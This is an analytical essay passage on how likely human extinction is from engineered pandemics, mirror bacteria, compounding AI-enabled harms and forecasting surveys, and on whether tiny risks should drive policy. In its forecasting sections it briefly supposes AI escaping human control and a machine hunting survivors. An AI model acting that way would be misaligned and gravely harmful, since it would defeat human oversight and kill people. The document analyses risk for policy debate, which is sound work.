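The philosopher David Thorstad has written a long series of essays arguing that advocates overstate such dangers. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) argues that Ord's case is too weak to support a figure near 1 in 30. Laboratory leaks and cheaper biotechnology are good reasons to expect more outbreaks, perhaps terrible ones, but much weaker evidence that an outbreak would kill the people who are hardest to reach. Elsewhere in the series, he writes that experts are mostly sceptical of extinction from disease.

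One reply is that Ord's figure covers existential catastrophe and not just extinction, so part of the disagreement is about definitions. Another is that the failures of weapons programmes in the 1980s are a poor guide to what laboratories could do in the 2080s. A third is that Thorstad's claim about what most experts think rests on a handful of panels and papers, which is rather thin support.

Proponents often withhold details of how a pathogen could kill everyone, because publishing them might help someone try. That is responsible, but it prevents outsiders from checking the most important step in the argument. Thorstad seems right that the published case does not support an estimate of 1 in 30, but the same lack of evidence also makes a very low estimate, such as 1 in a million, hard to defend.

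### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in a left or a right form, like a pair of hands. All known life uses the same form of each, so its proteins are left-handed and its DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria.

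Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, and so do many of the viruses and other organisms that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium, built from mirror-image molecules, might escape most of these defences. It could then infect people, animals and plants, and persist in soil and water. The main weakness in the pandemic scenario is that a community might survive by shutting out visitors, but that community would still be exposed to mirror bacteria in its own surroundings. The bacteria might also destroy the crops that survivors needed.

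However, nobody can make a mirror bacterium now, and Adamala and colleagues thought making one would take at least a decade and a large investment. It is also uncertain how well it would grow in the wild, where much of the food has the wrong handedness for it.

In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror life. The biochemist Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* that year that mirror organisms were still a long way off and that restrictions should not stop research on the molecules, some of which could become medicines. The two positions are compatible if governments can agree on which research a moratorium should cover.

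A lone attacker could not carry out a ten-year research programme, but he might copy the result of somebody else's. More capable agents could shorten such a programme, probably for well-funded laboratories first. The best protection is a rule against any of those laboratories finishing it, which is much easier to enforce while the work still needs rare skills and a lot of money.

### Harms that make one another worse

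Extinction or collapse might also result from several smaller harms combined. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) divides this argument into three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation and wider access to weapons; that these harms will interact, making the total much worse than their sum; and that the total will be large enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

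Suppose someone releases a disease while criminals are attacking hospitals and a propaganda campaign has persuaded a third of the public to refuse vaccines. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this danger "accumulative", in contrast to a single "decisive" event. Many modest harms weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* likewise describes AI as changing how global risks interact.

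The second claim is plausible, because disasters often compound. The third is the weakest. If the attacks on hospitals doubled the deaths from a disease that would have killed 5 per cent of humanity, 90 per cent would still be alive. Societies also respond to disasters, and a bad first year may lead to better defences in the second. Bales deliberately sets aside how AI could help defenders, and claims only that the scenario is plausible enough to deserve study. Compounding harms are a more credible route to a permanent dictatorship or an unrecoverable collapse than to human extinction.

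### What forecasters say

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on extreme risks with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants spent months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. The organisers defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000. Rose Hadshar summarises the results on AI, and Bridget Williams summarises the results on disease.

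Later surveys asked different people different questions. *Survey of AI safety leaders* reports the views of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience at a Harvard event with AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds and showed them one another's answers and reasons between rounds.

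| Who answered | Outcome | By | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 2100 | 0.01% |
| Seven biological-risk experts, 2022 | Extinction from any pathogen | 2100 | 1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% |
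| Harvard audience | Much the same | No date | About 50% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI advances rapidly | An AI catastrophe in which over 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |
| Delphi panel, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable harm from AI weapons and cyberattacks | 2030 | 21% |

The last figure is a mean and the others are medians. None of the questions is about the probability that a person will use AI to cause extinction. The first two include states and accidents, and the second also includes natural disease. The questions about AI combine misuse with AI acting on its own, which Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes as experts' two main worries.

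The superforecasters gave engineered pathogens a 0.8 per cent chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and thought extinction from them about 80 times less likely. For AI, they thought extinction only about six times less likely than a catastrophe of that size. Presumably they thought a machine that hunts survivors was more likely than a disease to kill everyone. If so, much of the risk in the AI figures comes from loss of control, and it would be a mistake to use them as estimates for misuse.

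The 21 per cent figure is the easiest to misread, because a few years of bad cybercrime could cause $100 billion in losses without killing anyone. The figure fell to 12 per cent with what the experts called pragmatic mitigations. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments, which set the threshold at some 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for the same year.

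### Why the forecasts are weak evidence

Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. People who attend a meeting on existential risk have mostly already decided that the risk is large, and even their estimates ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. One of them put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent and thought disempowerment more likely. The 2022 tournament included few experts on biological risk, and its organisers recruited partly through groups that work on existential risk.

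Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which two ways of asking when machines would be able to do all human work produced median answers more than 69 years apart.

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" despite debate during the tournament. According to a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders*, the middle 90 per cent of the tournament's non-zero estimates of the probability of extinction from AI ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent. A median leaves out most of this variation in what participants thought.

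The forecasters' short-term predictions give little guidance on whose estimates of long-term risk to trust. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress in AI that happened, and experts 24.6 per cent. That is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of AI's abilities. But across all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk.

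Another weakness of the biological forecasts is that readers cannot examine the arguments behind them. The organisers feared that participants would spread dangerous ideas, so they kept the questions about extinction from disease out of the main tournament, which meant that nobody had to give reasons for their forecasts.

### Should a tiny chance of extinction dominate policy?

Some people accept that extinction through misuse is very unlikely but still think preventing it should be the top priority, because so much would be lost. The strength of this argument depends on whose lives are counted in that loss.

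Counting only people alive now, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction each year is equivalent to about 8,200 deaths a year. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.01 per cent by 2100 is equivalent to around 10,500. In Righetti's scenario, in which AI helps many more people make viruses, epidemics started by small groups kill an average of 14,000 people a year. On those figures, extinction is a serious part of the problem but does not dominate it. With the biological-risk experts' estimate of 1 per cent, the equivalent deaths from extinction would be about a hundred times higher and would outweigh everything else.

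Counting future people greatly changes the result. Bostrom calculated that the Earth alone could support 10¹⁶ more human lives. If so, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would save ten million lives in expectation, more than almost any ordinary policy could.

But nobody can tell a risk of one in a billion from one in a trillion. Nearly every policy also has a remote chance of making things worse. Mass surveillance might prevent one extinction plot but slightly raise the chance of a permanent tyranny, and on this reasoning that tiny increase would also count for millions of lives. The calculation then depends on guesses that no evidence can correct, which is a good reason not to let it decide policy by itself.

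Thorstad has a more surprising objection, from his academic work. Suppose that each century is worth *v* and that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises that value by exactly *f* × *v*. Removing this century's risk altogether is therefore worth one extra century, which is a great deal but not astronomical. This is true however high *r* is, because the people saved face the same danger in the next century.

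The usual reply is that the risk will not stay the same. Ord thinks humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it survives. On that view, a life-saving measure now protects a very long future. But this argument depends on the size of today's risk, as *Critical review of The Precipice* points out in response to people who say that exact estimates are unimportant. If the risk from engineered pandemics is far below 1 in 30, the claim that the present is uniquely dangerous loses some of its support.

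Many policies are worthwhile whether or not misuse could cause extinction. Screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early, cleaning indoor air and keeping public models from giving dangerous help would all be valuable even if the worst attack killed ten million people. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special weight on future generations, already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Vermeer, who is sceptical about extinction, reaches a similar view. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the heating gases, better pandemic monitoring and more AI safety research, because these also reduce smaller, more certain harms.

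The probability of extinction matters more when a policy would require people to give up a lot. Vermeer rejects a halt to AI development because people would lose large benefits to avoid a highly uncertain danger. Someone who accepted the safety leaders' 25 per cent estimate would probably support a halt, though mostly because of the risk from AI that nobody controls rather than from deliberate misuse.

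Whether misuse could cause extinction also affects how to divide a budget. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* argues that the gravest biological disasters should get a larger share of the money because they could endanger civilisation. Most of that money would also protect people from ordinary epidemics. The clearest exception is a sealed refuge with supplies for a few thousand people. It would save almost nobody in an epidemic that killed ten million, so the case for building one depends almost entirely on the chance that an attack could kill everyone outside it.
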